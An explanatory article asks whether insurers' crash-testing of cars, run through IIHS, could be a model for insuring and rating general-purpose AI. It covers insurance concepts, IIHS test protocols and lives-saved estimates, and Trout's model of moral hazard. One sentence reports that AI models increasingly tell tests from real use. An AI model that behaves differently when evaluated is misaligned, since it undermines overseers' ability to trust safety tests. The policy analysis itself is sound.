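# Can Insurers' Crash-Testing of Cars Be a Model for Making General-Purpose AI Safer?

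## What would it mean to apply insurers' crash-testing to AI?

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) is a US nonprofit that crashes new cars and publishes the results. Three insurance associations founded it in 1959, and it describes itself as wholly supported by auto insurers and their associations. Its staff buy cars from dealers as ordinary customers would, according to IIHS's *About our tests*. They run the cars into barriers with dummies in the seats and grade the results good, acceptable, marginal or poor. This grade, called a crashworthiness rating, measures how well a car protects the people inside it in a standard crash. The institute cannot keep a poorly rated car off the market, but carmakers design with its tests in mind because they know that buyers look up the ratings, according to IIHS's *Who we are*.

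Some legal scholars and founders of insurance companies want insurers to play a similar role for general-purpose AI, the technology behind chatbots and coding assistants. Others doubt that insurers can measure or price the harm AI does, let alone reduce it. Both sides use insurance terms, most of which can be explained with one small example.

### How insurance works

Suppose 1,000 small firms each face a 1% chance, every year, of losing $100,000. Any one firm will probably lose nothing this year, but it might lose enough to close. Together, the firms can expect ten losses a year, or $1 million. An insurer that covers all of them therefore expects to pay out $1,000 per firm, and it charges each firm a premium of $1,000 plus something for expenses and profit. If the losses are independent, meaning that a loss at one firm doesn't make a loss at another more likely, the yearly total stays fairly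 close to the average. In about nineteen years out of twenty, the insurer will pay for between four and sixteen losses.

Insurers also set a policy limit, the most they will pay under a policy. With a limit of $60,000, the insurer's expected cost falls to $600 per firm, and a firm that suffers the loss must pay the other $40,000 itself.

An insurer can buy its own insurance, called reinsurance. It might pay another company to cover the part of its total yearly claims above $2 million. That protection should be cheap here, because a year should have more than twenty losses less than once in 500 years. Suppose instead that a single event, with a 1% chance each year, would hit all 1,000 firms together. The expected cost per firm is still $1,000, but the insurer pays nothing unless the event happens, and then it pays $100 million.

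All this assumes that every firm has the same 1% risk and that the insurer knows it. Usually neither is true, so insurers underwrite, which means deciding whether to insure an applicant, on what conditions and at what price. Suppose half of the firms have a 0.5% risk and the other half 1.5%. A flat premium of $1,000 still covers the claims if every firm buys, but the safer firms are paying $1,000 to cover an expected loss of $500, and some will drop out. If they all do, the insurer is left with 500 customers who cost it an average of $1,500 each. This is called adverse selection, which the *Glossary of Insurance Terms* from NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, defines as the tendency of people with a higher than average probability of loss to seek more cover than others do.

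Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss, and it can arise even when all the firms start out alike. If cover makes the firms careless enough to raise their yearly chance of a loss from 1% to 1.5%, there will be fifteen losses instead of ten. The danger grows with the policy limit, because a firm with more cover has less of its own money at stake. Insurers respond by making the policyholder pay the first part of any loss, inspecting premises, and charging careful customers less.

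A large part of the dispute over AI is whether these efforts do more than offset the moral hazard that insurers' cover creates. Cristian Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) uses the term "net regulatory effect" only for cases where they do. Trout is a researcher at a start-up that prepares standards and audits for AI insurance. In the example, an insurer that brings the rate of loss back down from 1.5% to 1% has only undone the harm its cover caused, so a net regulatory effect requires a rate below 1%.

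In the example so far, the $100,000 could be the firm's own loss, such as when its workshop burns down. Liability insurance covers what the policyholder must pay other people for harm done to them. It also matters to victims, because an insured defendant is more likely to be able to pay a court judgment in full, as the insurance law scholar Kenneth Abraham points out in *Liability Insurance and Accident Prevention*.

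### Who makes AI, who uses it and whom it harms

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines general-purpose AI as AI models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks across different contexts. Large language models are a familiar example, and the same model may draft contracts for a law firm, answer a shop's customers and write software for a bank. The legal definition in the EU's AI Act, given on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, adds that other companies can integrate such a model into many kinds of system. A model that many companies build on in this way is often called a foundation model.

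Three roles matter for insurance. The developer trains the model, and a company that trains the most capable models is called a frontier developer. The deployer is a business that uses an AI system in its own work or products. The injured third party neither built the system nor chose to use it. Suppose a retailer lets an AI agent handle its payments, and the agent sends a supplier's payment to a stranger's account. The AI company that trained the model is the developer, the retailer is the deployer, and the supplier is the injured third party. Often another firm built the payment agent on top of the developer's model and sold it to the retailer.

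Each of them may hold a different policy, or none. The retailer's liability might fall under its general liability policy, its cyber policy or its cover for professional errors. Schwarcz and Wolff, who study insurance law and cybersecurity policy respectively, write in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025) that AI risk runs across several such lines of insurance. The developer may also have liability cover, though probably not enough. The Washington think tank CSIS finds in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) that frontier developers cannot fully insure themselves against lawsuits. It adds that AI vendors cap their liability by contract, which pushes the remaining risk onto deployers and, through them, onto consumers.

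Any company that insures the supplier will have no particular interest in the retailer's software. The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue make a similar point about ordinary products in an article for the Cato Institute. They write that health insurers do little to make products safer, because they do not usually charge people less for buying safer ones or even track what people buy. A victim's own insurer seems no better placed to improve an AI system that somebody else runs.

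The car model has similar roles, though they don't match those in AI exactly. The insurers who fund the crash tests sell policies to people who own and drive cars, but the tests put pressure on carmakers. The closest AI equivalent would be for deployers' insurers to pool money to test developers' models. Many proposals that cite the car institute describe a different arrangement.

### Three things that could transfer

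Car insurers have promoted safety in several ways, including by jointly paying for crash tests and making the results public. These tests influence carmakers with which those insurers have no contract, and even drivers whose insurance has lapsed benefit from the stronger cars.

The conditions and prices in an individual policy have a narrower effect because they apply only to the customer who signs it. Ben-Shahar and Logue's Cato Institute article gives the example of Lojack, a transmitter that makes a stolen car easier to recover. Insurers often took 20% off the premium of an owner who installed one. They might similarly offer a discount to a retailer that has a person approve every large payment its AI agent proposes. Scholars use the term "regulation by insurance" for the broader idea that insurers reduce harm by setting conditions, prices and standards for those they insure.

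Insurers have also lobbied for public rules. They and other safety advocates campaigned for decades for an airbag requirement, winning a Supreme Court ruling along the way. Such a rule applies to every carmaker, regardless of whether buyers read ratings or what insurers charge, but it requires a government willing to make it.

Advocates of AI insurance often treat these as the same thing. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, credits the car institute in a single sentence with both crashworthiness ratings and lobbying for airbags, then recommends audits and risk-based pricing for AI companies. (Dattani and Kvist founded the start-up that would supply some of those audits.) CSIS lists the crash ratings among its precedents and describes one mechanism for all of them, in which insurers narrow their cover, raise premiums or impose conditions, and policyholders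 comply. Crash ratings work differently, because a carmaker strengthens a door to earn a better grade, not to comply with an insurance policy.

The difference affects what counts as evidence and how far each objection applies. If airbags save lives, that supports requiring airbags, but it is very little evidence on whether premiums can make a company careful. An insurer that doesn't know how to price a retailer's AI agent could still contribute to a public test of the model inside it. And insurers might learn almost nothing about the cost of a rare disaster from an excellent public test. Trout's longer paper is more careful about this difference than the joint article, since it lists pricing, monitoring and policy conditions separately from safety research and lobbying.

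### The proposal, the reply and six conditions

In the essay *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, law professor Weil (2026) argues that car insurers fund honest ratings because they pay for the harm cars do. Weil argues that a law requiring AI developers to carry liability insurance would give insurers the same stake in judging AI accurately. The requirement would cover the "insurable layer", Weil's term for harms that private capital can pay for, and would leave the most extreme catastrophes to other tools.

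Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that insurers have little data on AI harms, no easy way to assess a company's systems and no agreed set of safeguards to require. They add that one failure could affect many policyholders at once, because many companies rely on the same few models. They expect AI insurance to follow the pattern of cyber insurance, where they say premiums depend mostly on a firm's revenue and industry, and insurers help customers limit their liability without making their systems much safer.

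Weil's precedent is a shared test, but the remedy works through individual insurance policies, and the sceptics' evidence also concerns individual policies. This leaves open how much of the car model could apply to AI, which depends on six conditions.

1. Losses are frequent and mostly independent. Car crashes happen every day, and a crash in Ohio does not make one in Oregon any likelier. Insurers can therefore learn what crashes cost and spread that cost, much as in the example of the 1,000 firms.

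2. Insurers pool their loss data. The car institute's sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, collects data from companies with over 85% of the US market for private passenger vehicle insurance, and it publishes losses by make and model. No single insurer could see as much from its own claims.

3. The product stays the same for long enough. A car keeps the frame it left the factory with, so a rating still describes it years later. A developer can change an AI model while customers are using it.

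4. The test predicts harm. Running a car into a barrier at 40 miles an hour is worth the trouble only if the cars that do well also protect people on real roads. AI testing has an extra difficulty, which is that models have increasingly been able to tell a test from real use, as Bengio and colleagues report.

5. Insurers share the funding. Everyone can read a published rating, including insurers that paid nothing towards it, so each has some reason to let the others pay.

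6. Makers respond. Car buyers have an obvious interest in surviving a crash, and carmakers compete for their custom. Much of the risk from frontier AI falls on people who are not the developer's customers at all, as Weil stresses, so a poor rating might cost a developer few sales.

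## How did insurers' crash tests change cars?

IIHS published its first crashworthiness rating in 1995, 36 years after it was founded. According to IIHS, the associations that founded it in 1959 represented 80% of the US car insurance market, and at first it only passed their support on to other people's road safety work. In 1969 it became a research organisation under William Haddon, a doctor who had been the federal government's first highway safety chief. Until then, road safety had mostly meant preventing crashes. Haddon wanted to reduce the losses from crashes by any means that worked, including building cars in which people could survive a crash.

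That required data, so insurers told the institute to start collecting figures on crashes and repair costs, as IIHS recounts on its 50th anniversary page, and in 1972 it set up the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI). Insurers now send HLDI their claims, along with the policy limits, details of the drivers, and the "exposure", meaning how many cars they insured and for how long. Exposure is needed to turn the number of claims into a rate, since a hundred injury claims would be alarming for a model with 1,000 insured cars but reassuring for one with 100,000. One of HLDI's earliest findings was that small cars had higher collision losses than large ones, although many people believed that small cars could avoid crashes more easily.

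Insurers still pay for both institutes. More than 100 companies belong, and they write 94% of US private car liability premiums, according to IIHS's *Membership* page. IIHS opened its own crash laboratory in 1992 and began issuing ratings in 1995. The federal government had by then been publishing crash-test results for well over a decade, and insurers added harder tests.

### One test, step by step

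In 2012, IIHS introduced a harder front test, the small overlap test. By then, virtually every new car earned a good rating in IIHS's original front test, which runs 40% of the car's width into a barrier, but drivers of those cars were still dying in frontal crashes. About a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured them involved only the front corner of the car, according to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023). When a corner hits a tree or a pole, the impact often misses the frame rails, the long beams at the front that are supposed to absorb much of the energy.

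To reproduce such a crash, technicians first replace the petrol with a solvent so that they can measure any leak afterwards. They belt a dummy the size of an average man into the driver's seat and put grease paint on its head, knees and shins to mark whatever they hit. The car and dummy then sit for at least 16 hours at 20 to 22.2°C. A propulsion system accelerates the car to 40 miles an hour and releases it about 25 centimetres before the barrier, a steel plate 1.5 metres high on a base that weighs 145 tonnes. A quarter of the car's width, on the driver's side, hits the plate.

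IIHS's *Small Overlap Frontal Crashworthiness Evaluation Crash Test Protocol* (2017) allows an error of 0.6 miles an hour in the speed and one percentage point in the overlap. A speed error of that size changes the energy of the crash by only about 3%. Two cars that IIHS tests a year apart therefore go through almost the same crash, so their grades are comparable.

The grade combines three kinds of evidence. Sensors in the dummy record 32 measures of force, acceleration and movement, and each part of the body gets the grade of its worst result. Engineers also measure how far ten points around the driver moved during the crash, because a collapsing cabin can injure a taller or shorter person even when the dummy's readings look fine. Finally, they study high-speed film to see whether the belt and airbags controlled the dummy's movement. Each component adds demerits to the car's total, as set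 out in IIHS's *Small Overlap Frontal Crashworthiness Evaluation Rating Protocol* (2024).

| Grade on one component | Demerits if it is the head and neck, or the chest | Demerits if it is the car's structure, the thigh and hip, or the control of the dummy's movement | Demerits if it is the leg and foot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 20 | 10 | 4 |
| Marginal | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Acceptable | 2 | 2 | 1 |
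| Good | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A total of 0 to 3 demerits earns a good rating, 4 to 9 acceptable, 10 to 19 marginal, and 20 or more poor. A car whose only fault is marginal structure gets 6 demerits and is rated acceptable. Poor chest protection alone adds 20 demerits, enough for a poor rating, because chest injuries can be fatal.

IIHS publishes all these rules, so a carmaker can run the same crash in its own laboratory before a model goes on sale. For some ratings, IIHS accepts the carmaker's film and data, and occasionally runs its own tests to check them.

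### How carmakers responded

The first 11 cars in the small overlap test were midsize luxury and near-luxury models from 2012. Claims Journal (2012) reported that two earned good ratings, one acceptable, four marginal and four poor. The four rated poor were a Mercedes, an Audi and two Lexuses, so a high price evidently did not guarantee a good rating.

Carmakers strengthened the cabin, and some extended the bumper or added structures to engage the barrier. Many lengthened the side curtain airbags, because dummies' heads had been sliding off the front airbag into the gap beside it. About 10% of cars earned a good rating when the test began. Two-thirds of 2017 models did, according to IIHS's *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings* (2017). By 2023, virtually every car did.

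Scores might have risen anyway as cars improved in general. The best evidence that the test itself caused the redesign comes from the passenger side. IIHS had tested only the driver's side, since every car has a driver and many carry no passenger. It then ran the same crash on the passenger side of nine small SUVs that had good driver-side ratings. Only two did well enough for a good rating, and three would have been rated marginal or poor. Some manufacturers had strengthened the side that IIHS tested and neglected the other, whereas general progress in engineering would probably have improved both.

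IIHS published those results in 2016 and said it might make the passenger side count towards its safety awards. In 2017 it tested 13 midsize cars on that side, and ten earned good ratings. The comparison is loose, since these were a different class of vehicle, but an IIHS engineer noted that many had improved passenger airbags that seemed designed with the test in mind. The episode is also evidence that makers may respond narrowly, since they fixed what IIHS measured and it took a new test to get them to fix the rest.

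A crash test becomes less useful as cars improve. In 1995, about half the cars in the original front test earned marginal or poor ratings. From the 2013 model year, virtually all earned good ones, so the rating no longer helped buyers choose between them. In 2022, IIHS made the test harder by adding a second dummy in the back seat. The next year, only one of seven midsize cars and none of five small pickups earned a good rating in the new version, according to IIHS's *News releases*. IIHS had already made its side test harder in 2021 by using a faster, heavier barrier. It dropped its roof-strength test in 2022, when nearly every car passed it and federal standards had caught up.

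### Do people in better-rated cars survive more often?

A car could do well against a steel plate without protecting its driver any better in real crashes, so IIHS researchers compared drivers in frontal crashes between 2012 and 2020. For each small overlap rating, they divided the number of driver deaths by the number of drivers in police-reported frontal crashes, adjusting for the vehicle's type and weight and for who was driving. Drivers of good-rated cars were 12% less likely to die than drivers of poor-rated ones. The reduction was 11% for acceptable cars and 5% for marginal ones, though the 5% reduction was not statistically significant.

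Federal crash records do not identify small overlap crashes, so the 12 per cent figure covers frontal crashes of every kind, most of which the test was never meant to address. If small overlap crashes make up about a quarter of deadly frontal crashes, and the whole benefit falls on them, then a good rating would cut the risk in those crashes by roughly half. This is a rough calculation, not a finding. The gap between good and acceptable was only one percentage point, which suggests that the rating is better at picking out bad cars than at ranking decent ones.

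Other tests show larger effects, according to earlier studies reviewed in *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's crashworthiness ratings program* (Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan, 2026). In side crashes, drivers of good-rated cars had a 70% lower risk of death than drivers of poor-rated ones. In head-on crashes between a car rated good in the original front test and one rated poor, the odds of dying were 74% lower for the driver of the better car, with an uncertainty range of 28% to 91%. For all crashes between such cars, the same study's estimate was 34%, and the uncertainty range included no effect.

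Schumacher and colleagues then estimate how many lives the ratings have saved in total. They first compare death rates per registered vehicle:

E = 1 − (death rate in good-rated cars ÷ death rate in all other rated cars)

E is the share of deaths that a good rating prevents. If D is the number of deaths in a year, G₀ the share of rated cars with a good rating when the test began, and G the share in the year in question, then

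lives saved = D × E × (G − G₀) ÷ (1 − E × G)

Suppose 1,000 people died in side crashes in some year, E is 0.47 (the estimate for people wearing belts), and the share of good cars had risen from 20% to 80%. The formula gives about 450 lives saved, meaning that about 1,450 people would have died if the mix of cars had not improved.

Schumacher and colleagues estimate that five crash tests saved 48,352 lives from 1999 to 2024. The original front test accounts for about half of that total and the side test for more than a third. They value the lives saved at $538 billion, nearly 900 times the $600 million that insurers paid in. That ratio leaves out what carmakers spent on redesigning their cars, much of which car buyers presumably paid.

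The calculation also counts every increase in the share of good cars as an effect of the ratings. Some of those cars would surely have improved anyway because of federal rules, the government's own ratings or ordinary competition. The researchers partly correct for this by counting only cars that already had frontal airbags and, after the relevant federal rules came out, side airbags and electronic stability control, which helps drivers avoid skidding. They also point out that makers may have improved cars that IIHS never rated, which would make the true number higher.

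Differences between drivers are harder to remove. People in lower-rated cars wore seat belts less often, and calculating separately for belted and unbelted people brought the estimate down from 52,937 to 48,352. Part of that drop came from leaving out deaths where belt use was unknown. The researchers did not correct for age, sex or car weight, though their estimates of E are mostly close to those of earlier studies that did. All of them work for IIHS, which has an obvious interest in a high number. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, was more cautious in its own 2024 count. Apart from the first few years of the government's ratings, it credited no ratings programme with saving lives, because it had already counted the improvements to the cars themselves.

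The evidence that higher-rated cars protect people better is strong, particularly for side crashes. The figure of 48,000 lives saved depends on what carmakers would have done without the ratings, which nobody can observe.

### Publicity, premiums or laws?

IIHS attributes its influence to publicity. In its strategy for 2025 to 2029, IIHS-HLDI calls public awareness of the brand key to the effectiveness of its ratings and says it is considering advertising and work with influencers. The passenger-side episode fits this explanation, since carmakers responded to a published result when no law required them to. Roof strength fits it too. A new federal standard in 2009 required only the strength that IIHS would have graded marginal, yet virtually every car went on to earn a good rating. This evidence doesn't separate the effect of buyers' actual choices from that of carmakers' fear of bad press,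 but both depend on publishing the grades.

Premium discounts probably did much less, because the savings from a car that protects its occupants often go to another driver's insurer. Suppose Ann buys a car with a strong cabin and is unhurt when Bob carelessly drives into it. In most states, Bob's liability insurer would have paid for Ann's injuries, so that insurer saves money. Ann's insurer, the only one that could have offered her a discount for choosing the stronger car, saves little. But every prevented injury saves money for insurers as a group, so they have good reason to pay for crash tests together even where none of them would pay alone.

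The airbag is a harder case because it involved publicity, prices and a long political campaign. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in favour of the insurer State Farm, which had fought to restore a federal rule requiring passive restraints, devices such as airbags that protect people without any action on their part. By the end of 1989 carmakers had to provide an airbag or automatic seat belt for the driver, and from September 1997 they had to fit airbags for the driver and front passenger, according to Insurance Journal (2000).

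Insurers campaigned for airbags, but early data suggest that airbags did not reduce insurers' claims. *The Impact of Airbag Adoption on Relative Personal Injury* (Peterson and Hoffer, 1994) used HLDI's figures for the 1989 to 1991 model years. It found that when a model gained airbags, its injury and collision losses never improved relative to those of models with only belts, and usually got significantly worse. Yet the U.S. Department of Transportation estimates that seat belts and airbags together have prevented 425,000 deaths since federal rules first required them.

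HLDI's *Injury, Collision, & Theft Losses* (2000) explains that serious and fatal injuries are so rare among collisions that they have little influence on its injury results. Insurers' claims are mostly for sprains, bruises and repairs, so an airbag that saves a life may not show up in them at all. If insurers had followed only their own claims, they might have concluded that airbags were not worth supporting. This complicates Weil's argument that insurers fund honest ratings because they pay for the harm. They do pay for it, but deaths matter less to their finances than to the public.

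Demand from buyers also helped spread airbags. Mannering and Winston (1995), in *Automobile Air Bags in the 1990s*, concluded that carmakers offered airbags because customers would pay for them, and that customers became more willing to pay as they heard about people whom airbags had protected. On this view, the market was already delivering what the campaigners wanted. It is hard to say how much the law sped this up, but a law also covers the cars of people who would not have paid extra for airbags.

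IIHS is inconsistent about its own part in this. It says on its history page that it lobbied for decades for an airbag requirement, but tells insurers on its membership page that their contributions may be tax-deductible because it does not lobby. IIHS now supplies research, and allied groups take it to legislators, including Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a coalition of insurers and consumer groups. In *Tapping into the vast safety potential of loss prevention*, the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader says sponsoring the coalition costs each insurer about $200,000 a year, and cites a study that credits it with helping to pass 495 state safety laws.

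Changes to cars have sometimes begun with insurers' pooled claims data. HLDI found that cars with electronic stability control had 15% to 17% lower collision losses, and IIHS found that the system prevented serious crashes. More manufacturers began to fit it, and the federal government later required it.

### Did insurers help cut road deaths by 90%?

Advocates of AI insurance credit car insurers with much more. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) writes that insurers funded crashworthiness ratings and lobbied for airbags, "contributing to the 90 percent drop in deaths per mile over the 20th century". Trout and colleagues make the same claim in their joint article.

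The 90% figure itself is sound. It matches one from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), whose *Motor-Vehicle Safety* gives 18 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 1925 and 1.7 in 1997. The figures below for 1930, 1960 and 1990 come from an older document in the CDC archive. Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026) reports the latest federal estimate.

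| Year | Deaths per 100 million vehicle miles | Insurers' and federal programmes |
|---|---|---|
| 1925 | 18 | None of those discussed here |
| 1930 | 15.6 | None of those discussed here |
| 1960 | 5.1 | IIHS is a year old and supports other groups' work |
| 1990 | 2.1 | Federal car standards since 1968; airbags or automatic belts for drivers just required |
| 1997 | 1.7 | IIHS ratings are two years old |
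| 2025 | 1.1 | Thirty years of IIHS ratings |

The total fall between 1925 and 1997 was 16.3, of which 12.9 came before 1960. Almost 98% of the fall had happened by 1990, five years before the first IIHS rating. Cars that earned good ratings in 1995 made up a very small share of traffic in 1997. Crashworthiness ratings therefore explain almost none of the 90% fall.

Measuring the fall this way makes the progress after 1960 look small, because the rate was already much lower. In proportional terms, the rate fell by 72% up to 1960 and by another two-thirds by 1997, which is a large achievement. IIHS played a part in that later period, more through research than ratings. Its crash tests of fuel systems led to federal rules against leaks, its bumper tests led to the first federal bumper standard, and its work on young people and alcohol supported the laws that raised the drinking age to 21. So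 "contributing" is accurate, though vague about how much, and much of what IIHS contributed worked through governments.

Federal standards and seat belts have saved far more lives than insurers' crash tests. In a 2024 report summarised by Schumacher and colleagues, NHTSA estimates that half a century of vehicle safety improvements saved 40,348 lives in 2019. Seat belts account for about half of these, and NHTSA credits most of the total to federal standards. IIHS estimates that its own ratings saved an average of about 1,860 lives a year, though the figures for later years are well above that. State belt laws also deserve part of the credit, because seat belts work only when people wear them.

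NHTSA's count covers only vehicles, not the divided highways, guardrails, better lighting, and laws and policing against drink-driving that also lowered the death rate. Roads were improving long before anyone rated a car. There is no reliable way to divide the century's fall in the death rate among all these causes, since the belt, the guardrail and the cabin may together save a drunk driver's life in a crash.

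The years after the period Trout's claim covers are a fairer basis for judging ratings. The death rate has fallen by about a third since 1997, despite a sharp rise in 2020 and 2021. Over this whole period, IIHS can at least point to cars that changed in response to its tests and to drivers who survived more often in those cars.

### How cars met the six conditions

Losses from car crashes are frequent and steady. Americans drove about 3.3 trillion miles in 2024, and 39,254 people died in crashes, according to IIHS's *Fatality Facts 2024*. Between 2015 and 2024, the number of deaths never changed by more than 11% from one year to the next, even during the pandemic. An insurer with customers nationwide can forecast next year's claims reasonably well from this year's.

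Compulsory insurance makes the pool larger still. Massachusetts began requiring liability cover in 1927, and nearly every state now does, with New Hampshire the usual exception. Safe drivers cannot simply drop out, as half the firms did in the example of adverse selection, and insurers have steady premiums to fund research. Car owners and drivers must buy this insurance, whereas Weil would require it of the companies that develop AI, which is more like requiring carmakers to insure against crashes.

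Insurers' pooled data met the second condition but were not enough to validate the ratings. Deaths are so rare in claims that the studies of whether good-rated cars save lives relied on federal and police crash records. HLDI contributed the software that identifies a car's exact model from its serial number. The fourth condition, that the test predicts harm, would have been very hard to check if the government had not recorded every fatal crash on public roads.

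Cars also change slowly enough for a rating to stay useful. IIHS (2026) notes that the poor rating the Chevrolet Blazer earned in 1996 applied to every Blazer built from 1995 to 2004. When a maker redesigns a car, IIHS can buy and crash the new version.

Each IIHS member pays in proportion to its premiums, with new members starting at 20% of the full amount and reaching 100% in their fifth year. Insurers that don't join can still read every rating for free, but only members get the pooled loss data, the software for identifying cars, and videos to which they can add their own logos. IIHS has in effect bundled a public good with a private one, and companies with 94% of the market have decided that the bundle is worth paying for.

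The last condition, that makers respond, is easiest to meet when the rated feature protects the person choosing the product. Only 58% of the people who died on US roads in 2024 were inside passenger vehicles, and 18% were pedestrians. IIHS has found that vehicles with tall or blunt front ends are more likely to kill the pedestrians they hit, but that risk falls on pedestrians, not on the person buying a big pickup. IIHS now rates braking systems that detect pedestrians, which gives makers some reason to protect people outside the car.

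IIHS's tests of truck trailers suggest that crash tests can improve safety even when they don't protect the buyer. The institute tested the steel guards at the back of trailers, which stop a car from sliding underneath. A better guard doesn't protect the haulage company's own driver, but the eight largest North American trailer makers all improved their guards enough to earn the institute's award.

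## Do insurers make the firms they cover safer?

Most proposals for AI rely less on shared tests than on an insurer's influence over the companies it covers. Insurance scholars have argued for more than a decade about how strong that influence is.

In *Outsourcing Regulation*, Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012) argue that insurers are better placed than governments to collect information about some risks, and could give people better reasons to be careful. In a shorter Cato Institute article, they add that an insurer loses money when it sets the wrong premium, whereas a safety agency does not bear the cost of misjudging a danger. An insurer can also let firms choose between taking more precautions and paying a higher premium, where a regulator would impose one rule. A factory that can cheaply do more than the law requires can do so to earn a lower premium, while one that would find the same measures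 ruinous can pay the higher premium instead.

In *Regulation by Liability Insurance*, Baker and Swedloff divide what insurers do into seven kinds of activity. The examples below come mainly from Ben-Shahar and Logue.

| Kind of activity | Example |
|---|---|
| Pricing by risk | Florida insurers charge less for a house with clips that hold the roof on in a hurricane |
| Underwriting | A pollution insurer surveys a site before agreeing to cover it |
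| Contract design | The policy makes the customer take reasonable steps to limit the damage after an accident |
| Handling claims | Car insurers presume that the driver behind caused a rear-end collision |
| Loss prevention services | Insurers that cover workplace injuries advise employers on training and layout |
| Research and education | Home insurers pay for a laboratory that simulates hurricanes |
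| Dealing with regulators | Car insurers lobbied for airbags |

An insurer has good reasons to do these things. Once it has sold a policy, it keeps the money it would have paid out for any loss the customer avoids. And if it finds a cheap precaution that prevents expensive losses, it can require the precaution, charge less than its rivals and take their customers.

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in 2022 that most of these efforts only limit damage that insurance causes. A firm with a $20,000 deductible, for example, must pay the first $20,000 of each loss. It will take some care to avoid losses, but only because it is uninsured for that amount. Trout reports that Abraham and Schwarcz regard deductibles as an absence of insurance, not as a tool for making people careful. Trout concedes that they have a point, but answers that even a small deductible can change behaviour a good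 deal.

### Why an insurer may not pay for prevention

An insurer can lose money on prevention because the savings often come slowly and customers can leave. Suppose an insurer covers one of the 1,000 firms from the earlier example, which has a 1% chance each year of losing $100,000. For $500, the insurer can send an engineer whose advice permanently lowers that chance to 0.8%. The expected saving is $200 a year, so the visit would pay for itself in two and a half years. But the policy lasts only one year, and then a rival that didn't pay for an engineer offers to cover the firm for $800 plus expenses, based on its new 0.8% risk. The first insurer must match that price or lose the customer. Either way, it has spent $500 and got back $200.

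The insurer has a reason to keep what it learns to itself, because it would keep more of the benefit if its rivals could not tell that the firm had become safer. The firm could hire the engineer itself, since it will pay the lower premiums. But it may not know that the visit is worthwhile, and the insurer was supposed to provide that knowledge.

Research is even harder to protect, because a rival can copy a finding about which precautions work without winning over any customers. Trout accepts that this discourages insurers, but expects them to do more where a few companies dominate the market or where policyholders own the insurer.

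Car insurers avoided giving their rivals an advantage by paying for research together. Trout calls such cooperation the exception, and makes it sound easier than it was by crediting it to three major insurers. Three associations of insurers founded IIHS, so many more companies had to agree.

### Trout's model

In a December 2025 paper, Trout tries to work out when an insurer's efforts to make firms safer do more good than its cover does harm. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which stands to gain if more companies buy AI insurance, but finished the research before joining. Funding for the paper came from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, not from the company.

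The model starts from firms that take exactly the right amount of care, so that one more dollar spent on precautions would prevent only one dollar of harm. Real firms often take less care than this, for reasons that Trout calls distortions. Insurance then adds moral hazard, while the insurer's efforts push the other way. Trout draws this as a diagram, but it also fits into two lines:

loss rate without insurance = h + D

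loss rate with insurance = h + D + M − R

Here h is the loss rate when firms take the right amount of care, and D is the increase from the distortions. M is the further increase from moral hazard, and R is the reduction the insurer achieves. Insurance makes firms safer only if R is larger than M.

Suppose h is 0.6% and D is 0.4 percentage points, so uninsured firms have the 1% loss rate of the earlier example. Insurance makes them less careful, which adds 0.5 points. If the insurer's inspections and conditions cut the rate by 0.7 points, it ends up at 0.8%, and insurance has made the firms safer. If they cut it by only 0.3 points, it ends up at 1.2%, which is worse than having no insurance.

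D is the room for improvement. If D were zero, an insurer that pushed the rate below 0.6% would be making firms spend more on precautions than they were worth. Trout therefore looks first for reasons why an industry takes too little care, then asks whether insurers would do anything about them. Trout doesn't estimate any of these quantities.

### What makes frontier developers take too little care?

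Frontier developers are racing for market share. According to Trout, OpenAI spent over $5 billion on research and development in 2024, about one and a half times its revenue. Competition should encourage research that makes a chatbot more reliable, because reliability attracts customers. Preparing for rare disasters attracts very few customers, and Trout argues that developers neglect it. The evidence includes press reports that leading developers rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them only after releasing a model. In a survey that Trout cites, 70% of machine learning experts said that safety research should have a higher priority, though this result doesn't show how far spending falls short of the right amount.

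An accurate premium would not slow the race among AI developers, Trout says, because it would replace an uncertain future cost with a steady one of the same expected size. The developer would face much the same choice between safety and speed. To change that, the insurer would have to require minimum safeguards, which would give the industry a safety floor but would not bring it to the ideal amount of care.

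Safety research is also expensive to begin and easy for rivals to copy. A developer that finds a better way to control an untrustworthy AI agent pays the whole cost but shares the benefit with its competitors. An insurer covering most of the industry would gain from safer systems at all of its customers. Trout compares it to a fire insurer that covers a whole neighbourhood and gains when one fire-resistant house protects those around it. Even then, Trout doesn't expect insurers to fund entirely new ways of building AI that don't apply to their customers' existing products.

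Developers share a reputation too. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant damaged the entire US nuclear industry, including operators who had done nothing wrong. An AI disaster might do the same to AI developers, so each gains from the others' care and has some reason to skimp on its own. After Three Mile Island, the operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. Its inspections now affect what they pay for cover from their mutual, an insurer they own. Trout credits insurers with a good part of the industry's later safety record, although federal regulators could also revoke an operator's licence. An ordinary, investor-owned insurer was already covering the operators' liability when the accident happened.

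The textbook reason for making insurance compulsory is that some firms are judgment-proof, meaning they couldn't pay the damages a court could award. Trout was surprised to find that this problem mattered less than the other distortions. Trout takes $20 billion as about the most that insurers could cover for one company, and compares it with what developers had in mid-2025. A bill of that size could have bankrupted several start-ups, but Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. Trout also guesses that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. This is only an intuition, but it counts against Trout's own earlier work and Weil's, both of which treated inability to pay as the main problem.

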